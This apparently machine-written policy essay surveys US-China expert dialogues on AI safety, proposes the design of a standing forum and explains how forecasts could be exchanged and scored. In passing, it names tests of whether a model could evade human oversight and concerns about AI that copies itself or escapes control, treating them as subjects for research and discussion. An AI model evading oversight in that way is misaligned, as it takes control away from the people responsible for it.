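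The two delegations took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices showed what each side feared most. Lu said the games taught him that AI could give commanders better information faster, but could also create uncertainty that led to escalation. None of the participants wanted to lose control of events, but experts in a discussion can agree on that more easily than commanders in a real crisis, who may believe that the other side's "accident" was deliberate.

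Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* sets out three principles that the participants had agreed on by 2024. AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war, especially the duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm. Humans should exercise appropriate oversight or control over such weapons. Humans, not AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The two presidents endorsed this last principle in November 2024.

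The nuclear principle is the clearest of the three because it rules something out, whereas "appropriate" oversight could mean nearly anything. An officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is exercising some oversight, but the two militaries could disagree about whether it is appropriate.

### A glossary of terms that remain in dispute

The delegations found early on that they were using the same words differently, so they set up a working group on terminology. At their ninth meeting, in February 2024, they took up the first six terms, which concerned weapons systems in general, unmanned systems, autonomous weapons, lethality, autonomy and automation, and how people and machines interact. They published a glossary on August 30, 2024, and updated it on January 20, 2026.

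They compared definitions that American and Chinese government agencies had already published, rather than trying to write a common definition of each term. The comparison is useful because the two governments could both promise to give up "autonomous weapons" and mean very different things. The US Defense Department calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action. In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, China listed several further conditions for the weapons it thought unacceptable, including that nobody could stop them once they had started.

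Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who joined the working group in 2023, said its discussions continued even when other kinds of dialogue between the two countries had become very difficult. When members discussed the phrase "meaningful human control", they were more interested in finding out why each side understood it as it did than in settling on a definition. Xiao said the glossary of nuclear terms by the five recognized nuclear powers had encouraged the group to try compiling its own. That glossary had followed the one that American and Chinese scientists compiled in their talks on nuclear weapons.

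Yaqi Li, who wrote the China Focus essay, calls the AI glossary more precise than any terminology the US government has produced. That is hard to reconcile with Brookings's description of the first six terms as a comparison of official definitions, which cannot be more precise than the definitions themselves. The glossary is useful for showing negotiators where they are likely to misunderstand each other. Unlike the nuclear glossary, it has not yet led to an official version.

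### Disagreements inside the meetings

IDAIS publishes only what its signatories agree on, so outsiders know almost nothing about who objected to what or who declined to sign. The Brookings-Tsinghua group has been more open about its disagreements.

One of them concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people across a wide range of mental tasks. Ryan Hass of Brookings had the impression that his Chinese colleagues were more doubtful about when AGI would arrive, or whether it would. Lu confirmed that he, for one, did not believe the technology of the time, which relied on ever more data and computing power, would lead to AGI.

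Dong offered two explanations. The first was that Chinese thought treats intelligence as something people gain from experience and never complete, while Western philosophy leaves more room for knowledge that goes beyond experience. The second was that Chinese start-ups work on applications because they need to earn money quickly, while American investors are more patient. The philosophical explanation is not very convincing, because Yao and Zhang come from the same culture and were already signing warnings about existential risk. The explanation about investors is more convincing. Dong added that many Chinese experts expected a breakthrough within about five years, and Xiao described a "very fierce debate" on the subject within China.

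The group's members were speaking in January 2025, and AI has improved so much since then that some of them may have changed their minds. Nobody outside the group can tell, because the members have not published dated predictions that outsiders could compare with what happened.

Schneider thought that whether leaders believed a system was AGI mattered more than whether it really was, since leaders who believed it might let the system make decisions about war. If she is right, a forum would need to find out what each government believes about AI as well as what its scientists believe.

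The delegations also differ in what they can say about their own armed forces. When a webinar audience member asked how the American and Chinese approaches to military AI compared, nobody answered at first. Schneider then said that the United States had published policies on military AI and that participants in the dialogue were still waiting for comparable ones from China. The American participants therefore had more public material they could safely cite than their Chinese colleagues did.

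Xiao believed the dialogue had built understanding and trust among the experts, as she had hoped in 2019, but said that tension between the governments had made progress difficult and in some respects very limited. New sanctions made the meetings harder to hold. Lu thought AI safety was a more promising subject than the cyberspace rules he had worked on earlier, where states accuse each other of breaking norms and nobody can check the accusations. His reasons were that safety is more technical and that no country wants to lose control of its AI.

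### Smaller and one-off meetings

American and Chinese experts have also met in several other formats. In May 2024, within days of the first official talks on AI in Geneva, DefenseScoop (2024) reported on a Track II meeting of AI experts in Thailand. The meeting was probably part of a series run by INHR, a nongovernmental organization. Little about that series is public, so its influence is very hard to judge.

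Singapore's government took a more open approach, holding a conference on April 26, 2025 for researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China, and for people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The conference produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities with 88 signatories. Davies's *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* describes its three parts: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and controlling systems after release. Max Tegmark of MIT, who contributed to the consensus, told Davies that companies could share their safety concerns without sharing their "secret sauce".

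People agree more easily on what to study than on what to prohibit. A company can sign a list of research questions without changing its plans, and a scientist who thinks catastrophe unlikely may still want better tests. This probably helps explain why the Singapore Consensus has several times as many signatures as the early IDAIS statements.

In March 2026 the Safe AI Forum sent people to China for two smaller exchanges. At Fudan University in Shanghai, they and Chinese scholars compared how each country regulates frontier AI. At Tsinghua, Heide led a delegation that discussed safety research with Yao and his colleagues, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Yao was in London for the next IDAIS meeting a month later. Between meetings, exchanges like these serve some of the functions that a permanent secretariat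 would serve for a standing forum.

The most public of these encounters took place on Capitol Hill at the end of April 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders invited four scholars to discuss the existential risks of AI: Tegmark, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, and Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. The two Chinese scholars joined by video (Wong, 2026, *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*). All four agreed that people could plausibly lose control of advanced AI and that governments were doing too little about it.

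Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Xue also proposed "safe zones" in which researchers from the two countries could develop safety technology, recognize each other's standards and monitor risks together. The panel put Chinese scholars in front of an American political audience, which IDAIS has not done in its meetings. But it is hard for anyone to admit doubt at a public event chaired by a senator with a strong view of the subject.

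### Whose views the signatures represent

Several people have taken part in more than one of these dialogues. Three of the four speakers on the Sanders panel had signed IDAIS statements, and two of those three, Tegmark and Xue, were also involved in the Singapore Consensus. Fu Ying helped start the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and signed the IDAIS statements from Beijing and Venice. This overlap helps carry ideas from one meeting to the next, but it also means that several joint statements together are weaker evidence of broad agreement than they seem.

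Signatures on a joint statement are weak evidence of how many researchers share the signatories' fears, because organizers invite people who already care about the dangers of AI and only those who agree with the statement sign it. If a country had 10,000 AI researchers and only 5% shared those fears, an organizer looking for a dozen signatories would still have 500 people to choose from. The signatures would look much the same if 50% shared them.

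Prominent dissenters in the United States include Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and has dismissed fears of human extinction for years. The debate Xiao described suggests that the profession is also divided in China. Lu's doubts are also relevant, though he studies cybersecurity policy and does not build AI.

Chinese signatures are also harder to interpret because the signatories are close to the state. They would be unlikely to sign anything that Beijing strongly opposed, so their signatures are fairly good evidence of what the government will tolerate. The signatures are weaker evidence of what Chinese researchers privately think or what the government intends to do.

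This may not matter much if the aim is to draw attention to a danger, because a minister is more likely to listen to a few famous scientists than to a survey. It matters more if the aim is to correct what each country believes about the other. An American official who read the IDAIS statements and concluded that Chinese AI scientists as a group fear losing control of the technology could be badly wrong, and a Chinese official could make the same mistake about Americans.

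### What is still missing

None of the dialogues whose workings are public is at once bilateral, academic, regular and built around forecasts.

| Dialogue | Bilateral or wider | Who takes part | Closed or public | Output | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | Wider | Mostly AI scientists, with policy experts and some company staff | Closed meetings, public statements | Five statements, 2023–2026 | No date announced for a sixth meeting |
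| Brookings-Tsinghua | Bilateral | Mostly security experts | Closed, with occasional publications | Three shared principles and a glossary | Continuing, but no date announced for the next round |
| INHR | Bilateral | AI and security experts | Closed | Little published | Not public |
| Singapore Consensus | Wider | Scientists, labs and officials | Closed conference, public report | List of research priorities | Researchers and funders choose what to take up |
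| Safe AI Forum exchanges in China | Visiting delegation and Chinese hosts | Scientists and policy researchers | Closed | No joint statement | IDAIS met in London a month later |
| Sanders panel | Mainly bilateral | AI and policy scholars | Public | Joint warning | None announced |

IDAIS meetings have been about five to ten months apart, which is frequent enough to maintain friendships but is not a fixed schedule. The Brookings-Tsinghua memos explained how AI fails, the argument about AGI was partly about dates, and the London signatories made a prediction together. But none of these groups is known to have asked each member for a separate forecast and later checked who was right. This is a more serious shortcoming than the lack of a fixed schedule.

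Neither of the two main series appears to have announced a new meeting since August 2026. Brookings has instead held public events about the official talks between the governments. These included an October panel, covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), and a November webinar, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (Brookings, 2026). The Brookings-Tsinghua group often meets quietly, so it may have held a round without announcing it.

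The table does not include every dialogue. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace convenes Track II talks between American and Chinese AI experts, and in September NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) described an informal network of such talks at universities and think tanks. One of these groups may already be exchanging forecasts in private. If so, its members could tell the founders of a new forum whether exchanging forecasts this way works, so the founders would do well to ask around before they start.

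## Who should attend, how often, and what can safely be discussed?

The fullest advice on running a forum of this kind is still the 2023 report by Guest and colleagues. Hardly anyone had held a dialogue on AI safety when they wrote it, so they studied Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of genetic engineering, and a series of workshops on AI ethics that has brought together people from Eastern and Western countries since 2019. They also used two handbooks by people who had run Track II talks, and relied on their own experience of AI governance for what these sources didn't cover.

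None of these sources fits very well. The handbooks are mainly about ending violent conflicts, often within one country. Asilomar produced safety guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health adopted, but only 12 of its 139 participants came from countries that were not American allies. Guest and colleagues admit that they did not search the literature systematically and had little experience of safety dialogues. They also say that the answers to several questions, including whether to publish participants' names, will vary from case to case.

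### Choosing the members

Guest and colleagues favor including third countries partly to make the talks feel less like a contest, but also because those countries have leading AI researchers and their governments may distrust conclusions that two great powers reached alone. But inviting the best researchers regardless of nationality could favor the American side. Of the ten countries that publish the most AI research, India is the only one besides the United States and China that is not clearly an American ally. Choosing neutral participants instead may mean accepting people who know less about the subject. A few members from countries such as Singapore or Switzerland would bring some of the benefit and still leave most of the time for Americans and Chinese to question each other.

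Scientists from frontier labs know things about unreleased models that academics do not. That knowledge is the best reason to invite them, but also to exclude them, because they could leak it. Their employers may also forbid them to attend. Guest and colleagues suggest that organizers consider excluding researchers who work directly on advancing capabilities, unless their presence seems particularly valuable. One compromise is to keep the permanent seats for academics and invite lab scientists to single sessions on subjects with little risk of leaks, though their presence might also give the forum more influence.

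Organizers should look for people who keep to the rules, have good contacts and are willing to depart from official positions. Guest and colleagues also want members who disagree about the other country, including some who are hawkish towards it. This is good advice but hard to follow, because a hawk may not want to come and a Chinese scientist who openly disagrees with Beijing may not get permission to attend.

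Rotating a forum's members builds more friendships but weaker ones. In the nuclear strategy dialogue in Beijing and Hawaii, Chinese participants took three to five years to open up, or roughly four to seven meetings. Meeting twice a year could shorten this to two to four years if openness depends on the number of meetings, but not if it depends on the time elapsed. Either way, two-year terms would be too short. The speed of AI development is a separate reason to meet twice a year, since a year-old forecast may already be out of date.

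### Venue, language and facilitators

Singapore and Switzerland are the usual suggestions for a venue because both get on fairly well with Washington and Beijing. The handbooks also recommend somewhere comfortable, easy to reach and suitable for shared meals and excursions. These features matter because much of the useful conversation at Pugwash and in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue happened outside the formal sessions.

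Most Chinese AI scientists can work in English, but if organizers choose only fluent speakers, they will exclude some good people, and those who remain may be unusually familiar with Western ways of thinking. Interpreters slow conversation and need to understand machine learning as well as both languages. A glossary of disputed terms helps with or without interpreters.

Guest and colleagues describe three ways a facilitator can contribute, drawn from a handbook by Peter Jones, an experienced organizer of Track II talks. A facilitator can supply a relevant finding, point out that two people are using a word differently, or comment on how the discussion is going. Jones once noticed that each delegation thought its own country's politics was messy and the other's was orderly, so each expected the other to move first. He broke the deadlock by pointing this out. Americans and Chinese discussing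 AI could easily make the same mistake, for example by assuming that the other government controls its labs completely.

When the whole group is stuck, a smaller group of specialists may do better. Jones suggests that Indian and Pakistani submariners might make progress where their full delegations could not, because they share an unusual profession. US and Chinese researchers who test AI models for deception have a similar advantage.

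### Money and secrecy

Guest and colleagues recommend funding from foundations that have no strong ties to a political party and no reputation for being hawkish or dovish about the participating countries. They cite Eaton's support for Pugwash as a warning. Money from a frontier lab would undermine the claim that the academics are disinterested, and the Pentagon's withdrawal from the Hawaii dialogue shows the danger of relying on one government. Full neutrality is impossible because the Chinese members' universities depend on the state. But a foundation could at least pay for the secretariat while each delegation paid for its own travel, so that neither side paid for the other.

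Most organizers adopt the Chatham House rule, which forbids revealing who said what. The rule helps people speak freely, and it can keep a good idea from being dismissed because the person who suggested it is unpopular.

There is a better case for publishing names. Secrecy protects members from political attacks, but a scientist gains no credibility from meetings that nobody knows she attended. Paul Berg, the main organizer of Asilomar, thought that inviting journalists had kept the conference from looking like a secret meeting whose conclusions everyone else had to accept. Guest and colleagues suggest publishing the names of only those who are willing, and stating that the list is incomplete. They think hiding anyone's attendance from the governments would be neither possible nor desirable.

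A readout shows each country that experts in the other share its worries. It also tempts members to spend their time negotiating wording and to leave out their disagreements, as at IDAIS. A forum built around disagreement should publish a shorter readout that includes the questions its members could not settle.

### Subjects that leak little and subjects that leak much

A conversation about AI safety can spread know-how that helps others build more dangerous systems. It can also reveal how advanced a country's or developer's AI is, which is known as capability disclosure. In May 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published a brief on Track II topics to help organizers avoid both.

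Discussing safety research can leak know-how because that research often makes AI more useful. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts.

Capability disclosure is harder to prevent, because a listener can infer a lot from an innocent remark. Suppose a Chinese scientist thinks there is a 20% chance that an American lab has a model that could help design a biological weapon. She then hears that the lab has begun testing for that ability. If 90% of labs with such a model would start testing, and 15% of labs without one, her estimate should rise to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.12), or 60%. If all labs ran the same tests routinely, she would learn nothing from the remark. Discussing practices that are already common is therefore safer than discussing what a lab has recently changed.

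The brief covers seven themes. The table gives examples from five of them.

| Theme | Safer | Riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety practices | Lessons from risk assessments and outside audits | Technical details of how a lab audits its own models |
| National regulation | Experience with existing rules | Which dangers are most urgent, if the answer draws on unreleased models |
| Keeping dangerous AI from third parties | When researchers should delay publication | How a lab protects its model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned |
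| Safety methods | Detecting abnormal behavior; stopping AI systems from seeking power | Better ways to train models on human feedback |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Whether a model could evade human oversight | Whether a model could help build weapons |

Tests for escaping human control, in the last row, are safer to discuss than tests for helping with weapons, even though escape sounds worse. Testers usually try to bring out the ability they are testing for, so a scientist who explains how to do this for weapons is giving a rival something it could use against her country. A rival has much less use for an AI that escapes its own operators. The distinction is imperfect, because the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns in a brief that tests of whether a model can act on its own may help people build better AI agents, and agents are worth far more now than when the brief came out.

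Participants need to take care even when discussing methods for preventing misuse, because the two countries define misuse differently. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so a better filter for harmful requests could also improve censorship.

It is unclear whether disclosure makes a race more dangerous. In one formal model cited in the brief, more information about rivals' capabilities increases the danger, but in another it does so only when a small lead gives a large advantage. According to the brief, national security is the stronger reason for caution, since a rival could exploit a weakness it learned about.

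Guest and colleagues think people should not exaggerate the danger of spreading know-how, since researchers can already publish any insight they want to share. Academics do publish most of what they know within months. The argument is weaker for lab scientists, whose employers publish less. Their brief also doesn't address espionage against people who travel to meetings, a danger members could reduce by leaving their work laptops at home.

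### Technical work that rivals can share

Some members may want to build something together as well as talk. Secrecy did not rule this out even during the Cold War. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* reports that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

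The paper judges four areas of AI safety by asking whether joint work would advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm. It finds the least risk in verification research and in writing shared protocols. Verification research develops ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Shared protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Shared computing infrastructure is riskier because people could use it for other purposes, and joint testing may require access to the models.

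Verification carries its own risk because a country that helped design the checking system could hide a flaw in it and later cheat undetected. The paper suggests developing such systems in public and paying people who find flaws. These are expert judgments about risk, not measurements, and the paper does not estimate how useful each kind of work would be.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reaches a similar conclusion about verification and adds standards for managing risk. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information about aviation safety. The comparison is fair for companies, but the US and China each also have to worry that the other is preparing for war.

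Incident reporting seems an especially good subject for academics, because they can design a reporting form without knowing about any secret incidents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes that reports in different countries have common fields for what happened, which systems were involved, and the type and severity of harm, and that countries also share near misses. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends deciding beforehand what people may share, what is off limits, and who may see the more sensitive reports. A forum could adopt the same rule for its own conversations.

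*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests much more disclosure, with the American and Chinese governments telling each other where their major AI data centers are and how capable their internal models have become. Each could then judge whether the other was close to something catastrophic. This is consistent with the advice to keep academics away from such facts, because only a government can choose to reveal its own secrets. Forum members could still work out which facts would be most reassuring to exchange.

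### What official documents have in common

A topic can be safe to discuss and still be unproductive if the two sides see it too differently. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, standards, party documents and company papers, which they read in the original languages. They went through each document line by line and sorted 430 quotations into categories of risk and regulation. Two of the researchers then rated how far the countries agreed on each category.

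The paper found strong agreement between the United States and China that AI should be reliable and that users should know how it works. Agreement was moderate on bias, robustness, interpretability, cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, and weak on privacy. On methods of regulation, the two countries agreed strongly about using AI to improve safety and consulting many kinds of people. They agreed moderately about testing, audits, licensing and watermarks, and weakly about legal liability and limits on data or computing power.

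Both countries wanted to test models before release, but for different things. A Chinese state-linked institute listed hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. American officials asked whether AI would make it easier to build a chemical weapon. Officials from the two countries could therefore agree that "chemical risks need testing" while having different tests in mind.

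Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, and much of the American evidence comes from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded. They also relied on discussion between coders and did not measure how often the coders agreed independently. The ratings are therefore a rough guide to official language in 2024 and do not show what either government wants now.

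Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that scientists in groups such as IDAIS discuss how AI could help make other AI safer. That is a sensible way to start, but a forum meant to correct mistaken beliefs should not spend most of its time on common ground. Chinese documents covered AI that copies itself or evades human control much less than American ones did. An American would learn more from hearing why than from hearing that both countries favor reliability. Siddiqui and colleagues also say that overlap does not show where dialogue would be most valuable.

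Much of this advice comes from a small group. Guest co-wrote both the 2023 report and the brief on topics, and Siddiqui, who works at Heide's Safe AI Forum, helped lead both the document study and the technical cooperation study. They know the subject well, but people who organize dialogues may overestimate how much one can safely cover.

### American limits

US export law can apply to a conversation. If an American gives controlled technical information to a Chinese citizen, the law treats this as an export to China, even if both are in California. Published information and the results of basic research that scientists intend to publish are exempt. An academic can therefore discuss her papers freely, but an engineer who explains an unpublished training method may need a license.

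*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* describes the usual precautions for academics. They assess whether others could misuse the research, look for military ties, check whether collaborators or their institutions are on sanctions lists, and check whether the subject is on the list of controlled technologies. In early 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu AI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its list of restricted organizations. Zhipu's chief executive had signed an IDAIS statement the year before. Such a listing restricts exports to an organization but does not forbid talking to its staff, though a cautious university lawyer may still advise against it. The Treasury's sanctions are stricter, and even paying for a sanctioned person's hotel room could be illegal.

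A 2020 presidential proclamation denied student and exchange visas to many Chinese graduate researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. State governments add their own rules. In November 2024, the governor of Texas barred public university employees from traveling to China on official business.

Many scientists may fear investigation more than any particular rule. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022 to counter Chinese economic espionage, also led to charges against academics. Prosecutors accused Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, of hiding ties to China, then dropped the case a year later. Chinese American researchers have the language skills and contacts that a forum needs, but also the most reason to stay away. Written approval from a member's university before each meeting would help protect the member, though it would not stop an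 investigation.

### Chinese limits

China's revised secrecy law, in force since May 2024, covers state secrets and also "work secrets", which are facts that are not officially secret but could cause harm if they got out. A Chinese scientist may not know in advance whether an ordinary remark about her laboratory would reveal a work secret.

Travel has also become harder. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that China had already stopped some senior AI engineers from going abroad because it feared that Western companies would hire them. 정 (2026), in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* ("China tightens control over key AI and chip talent, extending exit limits to families"), relays a Bloomberg report that leading AI experts at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need approval to travel. In September, officials extended the requirement to the spouses and children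 of some executives. According to Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026) ("Top AI experts may not travel abroad"), even a short private trip requires permission from the central authorities in Beijing. China has also long restricted foreign travel by university researchers.

A separate regulation took effect on September 15, 2026. According to the text published by Sinocism, a newsletter about China, government departments may stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The same article of the regulation limits bans for some other offenses to between six months and three years, but sets no limit for this one. Song and Guan, who analyzed the regulation for a Chinese law firm, stress that it requires an actual violation, so officials cannot use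 it against people just because of their job or employer.

As written, the new regulation poses little risk to a scientist who discusses published research. But in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian warns that officials can define such offenses vaguely and that outsiders will understand the rule only once there are cases. As of November 6, the Japanese firm Timewell (2026) had found no reported cases and no detailed instructions for applying it. Asia Times (2026) reports that anyone who issues an invitation letter is liable for its authenticity. A forum's secretariat should therefore describe each meeting exactly in its invitations.

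These rules complicate the choice of venue. For a meeting in Singapore, every Chinese member who needs approval must get it before attending. If each of ten members independently had an 80% chance of approval, all ten could come 11% of the time, and at least seven could come 88% of the time. In practice, one decision in Beijing could stop them all, so inviting substitutes would not help much.

A meeting in China avoids this problem but creates others. China Daily reports that the new rules restrict entry for foreigners on China's sanctions lists, which could exclude some of the American hawks a forum might want. Americans may also fear detention. In June, Chinese authorities detained the American political analyst Min Zin in Yunnan province. The US government says they are holding him improperly, while the Chinese government says he is suspected of breaking Chinese law.

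### Preventing other harms

Taking part in a forum can hurt its members, because critics may accuse them of helping an enemy and officials may think they are making foreign policy without permission. The second complaint has a legal basis in the United States, the Logan Act of 1799, although nobody has ever been convicted under it. Guest and colleagues recommend inviting people with different political views, saying clearly that members represent only themselves, and avoiding broader disputes between the countries. It would also be wise to tell both governments about each meeting beforehand. These steps won't satisfy people who object to all contact with China, but they would help a member's university defend her.

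Soviet officials tried to use Pugwash for propaganda, a harm that Guest and colleagues do not list. A government could quote part of a readout to suggest that foreign scientists support its policies. Members can make this harder by approving the English and Chinese versions together, avoiding praise for any government's initiative, and including their disagreements in the text. The secretariat should also be free to correct a misleading quotation without every member's agreement.

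The most awkward danger is that discussing catastrophe will make people want the technology more. Guest and colleagues say that they and people they know have repeatedly seen warnings about powerful AI make others want their own side to build it faster. Their evidence is anecdotal, but the reaction is easy to understand. They advise facilitators to keep returning to accidents that would hurt everyone and to spend little time on military uses. A forum that follows this advice mostly leaves out a subject that matters a great deal to both governments, but the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue already covers it.

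### A specimen year

One way to combine these choices is a forum of 25 members, with ten from American universities, ten from Chinese universities and five from third countries, at least three of which are not American allies. Members would serve staggered five-year terms, so five would leave each year. Lab scientists would attend single sessions as guests. A foundation with no stake in AI companies would pay for a small secretariat in Singapore with one American and one Chinese deputy director.

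| Month | Activity | Output |
|---|---|---|
| January | The secretariat circulates the agenda and a list of forbidden subjects, informs both governments, and starts on visas and exit permits | Agenda and invitation letters |
| March | Members submit forecasts separately | Confidential record |
| May | Four-day meeting in Singapore | One-page readout in both languages |
| June–July | Members brief officials, universities and labs at home | Private note on which ideas they passed on and to whom |
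| September | Two working groups meet by video, using published research only | Draft incident form; new glossary entries |
| November | Three-day meeting in Geneva | List of disagreements, with notes on which ones have narrowed |
| December | The secretariat reviews the year and the committee picks five new members | Short public report |

On the first day in Singapore, members compare their forecasts and explain the largest differences. On the second, they split into two small groups, one on tests for AI that evades oversight and the other on what should count as a serious incident. On the third, they discuss what each side fears about the other's conduct, with no guests present. They draft the readout on the last morning, and the afternoon is free.

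If fewer than six Chinese members can leave the country, the secretariat moves the meeting to a Chinese city or, if too few Americans are willing to go there, holds it by video. Members who have already met can work together reasonably well by video, as the Brookings-Tsinghua group found during the pandemic. The first meeting should be held in person, even if that means postponing it.

Based on Founders Pledge's figures for a typical session, the two main meetings would cost $200,000 to $600,000 a year, plus the secretariat's salaries.

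## How could the two sides exchange forecasts?

Forecasts suit a standing forum because members can check them at a later meeting. They also show what each side expects without revealing how anyone's AI system works. After several years, each member has a forecasting record that the others can inspect.

Some academics will need persuading to make forecasts. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) notes that AI researchers became wary of predictions after the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for overpromising. University researchers are still somewhat cautious, although it is now hard to find a concrete task that they are sure AI won't soon do. They will probably be more comfortable forecasting one year ahead than fifty.

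### The procedure

1. Members agree on the questions and on the rules for settling them. Each question needs a deadline, a source that will decide the answer, and a person who rules on unclear cases. Members approve the English and Chinese wording together.
2. Each member privately sends the secretariat a probability and a few sentences of reasons. Nobody sees anyone else's number first, so a famous professor can't pull the others towards his.
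3. The secretariat circulates the numbers and reasons without names. At the next meeting, members discuss the largest differences.
4. Members revise their forecasts privately. The secretariat keeps both versions, which show whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.
5. The forum publishes the forecasts or seals them. To seal a file, the secretariat can publish a "hash", a short code computed from the file, which later proves that nobody has altered it.
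6. After the deadline, the secretariat settles the questions and scores the forecasts, and members discuss what they missed.

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, set a precedent for doing this on a larger scale when it ran a tournament on threats to humanity in 2022. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar (2023) describes how 169 people went through four stages over four months. About half were experts, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

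Both panels would need to answer the same version of each question, because the way a question is asked can change the forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some respondents named the year by which they thought it 50% likely, and their answers implied a wait of 17 years. Others gave the probability that it would exist by certain fixed years, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years for the same 50% chance. If the American and Chinese panels got different versions, the forum could mistake the effect of the wording for a 17-year disagreement.

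People can also misread a result. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel what share of its members would say in 2030 that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute originally reported this as the probability of the rapid scenario and later corrected it. The two are different because a panelist could be certain that the rapid scenario would not happen and still expect 23% of her colleagues to say that it had.

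### Scoring and combining forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy for forecasts on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose the American panel gives an event a 40% chance, the Chinese panel gives it 15%, and it happens. The Americans score (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36, and the Chinese score (0.15 − 1)² = 0.7225. Lower scores are better, so the Americans did better, though neither panel did well.

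The forum can also pool the two forecasts into one. The simplest way is to average them, which gives 27.5% and a score of about 0.526. Another way is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 40% becomes 0.40/0.60 = 0.667 and 15% becomes 0.15/0.85 = 0.176. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives 0.343, and converting that back to a probability gives 0.343/1.343, or about 25.5%.

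| Forecast | Probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| American panel | 40% | 0.360 | 0.160 |
| Chinese panel | 15% | 0.723 | 0.023 |
| Average | 27.5% | 0.526 | 0.076 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 25.5% | 0.554 | 0.065 |

The average forecast never scores worse than the average of the two panels' scores, which is 0.541 here. The better panel may still score better than the average forecast, but nobody knows beforehand which panel that will be.

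The choice of pooling method matters more for rare disasters. If one panel gives a catastrophe a 10% chance and the other gives it 0.1%, the average is about 5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1%. The average barely reflects the second panel's confidence that the catastrophe won't happen. Whichever method the forum uses, it should report both panels' numbers next to the pooled one, because it was set up to find such disagreements.

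A single question is weak evidence of which panel forecasts better. Suppose the American panel gives an event a 40% chance, the Chinese panel gives it 15%, and 15% is correct. The event would still happen about one time in seven, and the Americans would then score better. If the forecasts and the true chance were the same on every question, the Americans would still have the better total score 18% of the time after ten questions and about 7% of the time after twenty.

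At five questions a year, the forum would need four years to reach twenty. That estimate is optimistic because the calculation treats the questions as independent, and one unexpectedly strong AI model could decide several of them at once. In the first few years, members will probably learn more from each other's reasons than from the scores.

### The London forecast

At the London IDAIS meeting in April 2026, American and Chinese scientists signed a joint forecast that, on current trends, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within the next year. They gave no probability and no rule for deciding whether the forecast had come true.

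It is also unclear which actors the forecast covers. The official Chinese translation, which Tsinghua University published with the English text, describes actors with "extremely limited resources". An English news report from Tsinghua says they have "minimal technical capacity". A rich criminal gang with no skilled hackers would fit the news report's description but not the Chinese translation's.

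The two official versions differ on how likely the damage is. In the English version, "some damage is now likely", but in the Chinese version some damage is now hard to avoid, which is stronger. Near the end, significant damage in the coming year is "likely" in English, but the Chinese word, *kěneng*, usually means only that it may happen. If the signatories had written "70%", the two versions would almost certainly have matched.

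"Certain state-level capabilities" is the vaguest part of the forecast. The statement says that some AI systems can already carry out attacks that used to take specialists weeks, so anyone with access to those systems can do the same. If such attacks count, the forecast was close to true when the scientists signed it. A strict reading would require an unskilled group to do something like shut down a power grid. A signatory could reasonably have given the forecast a 95% chance on the loose reading and 20% on the strict one.

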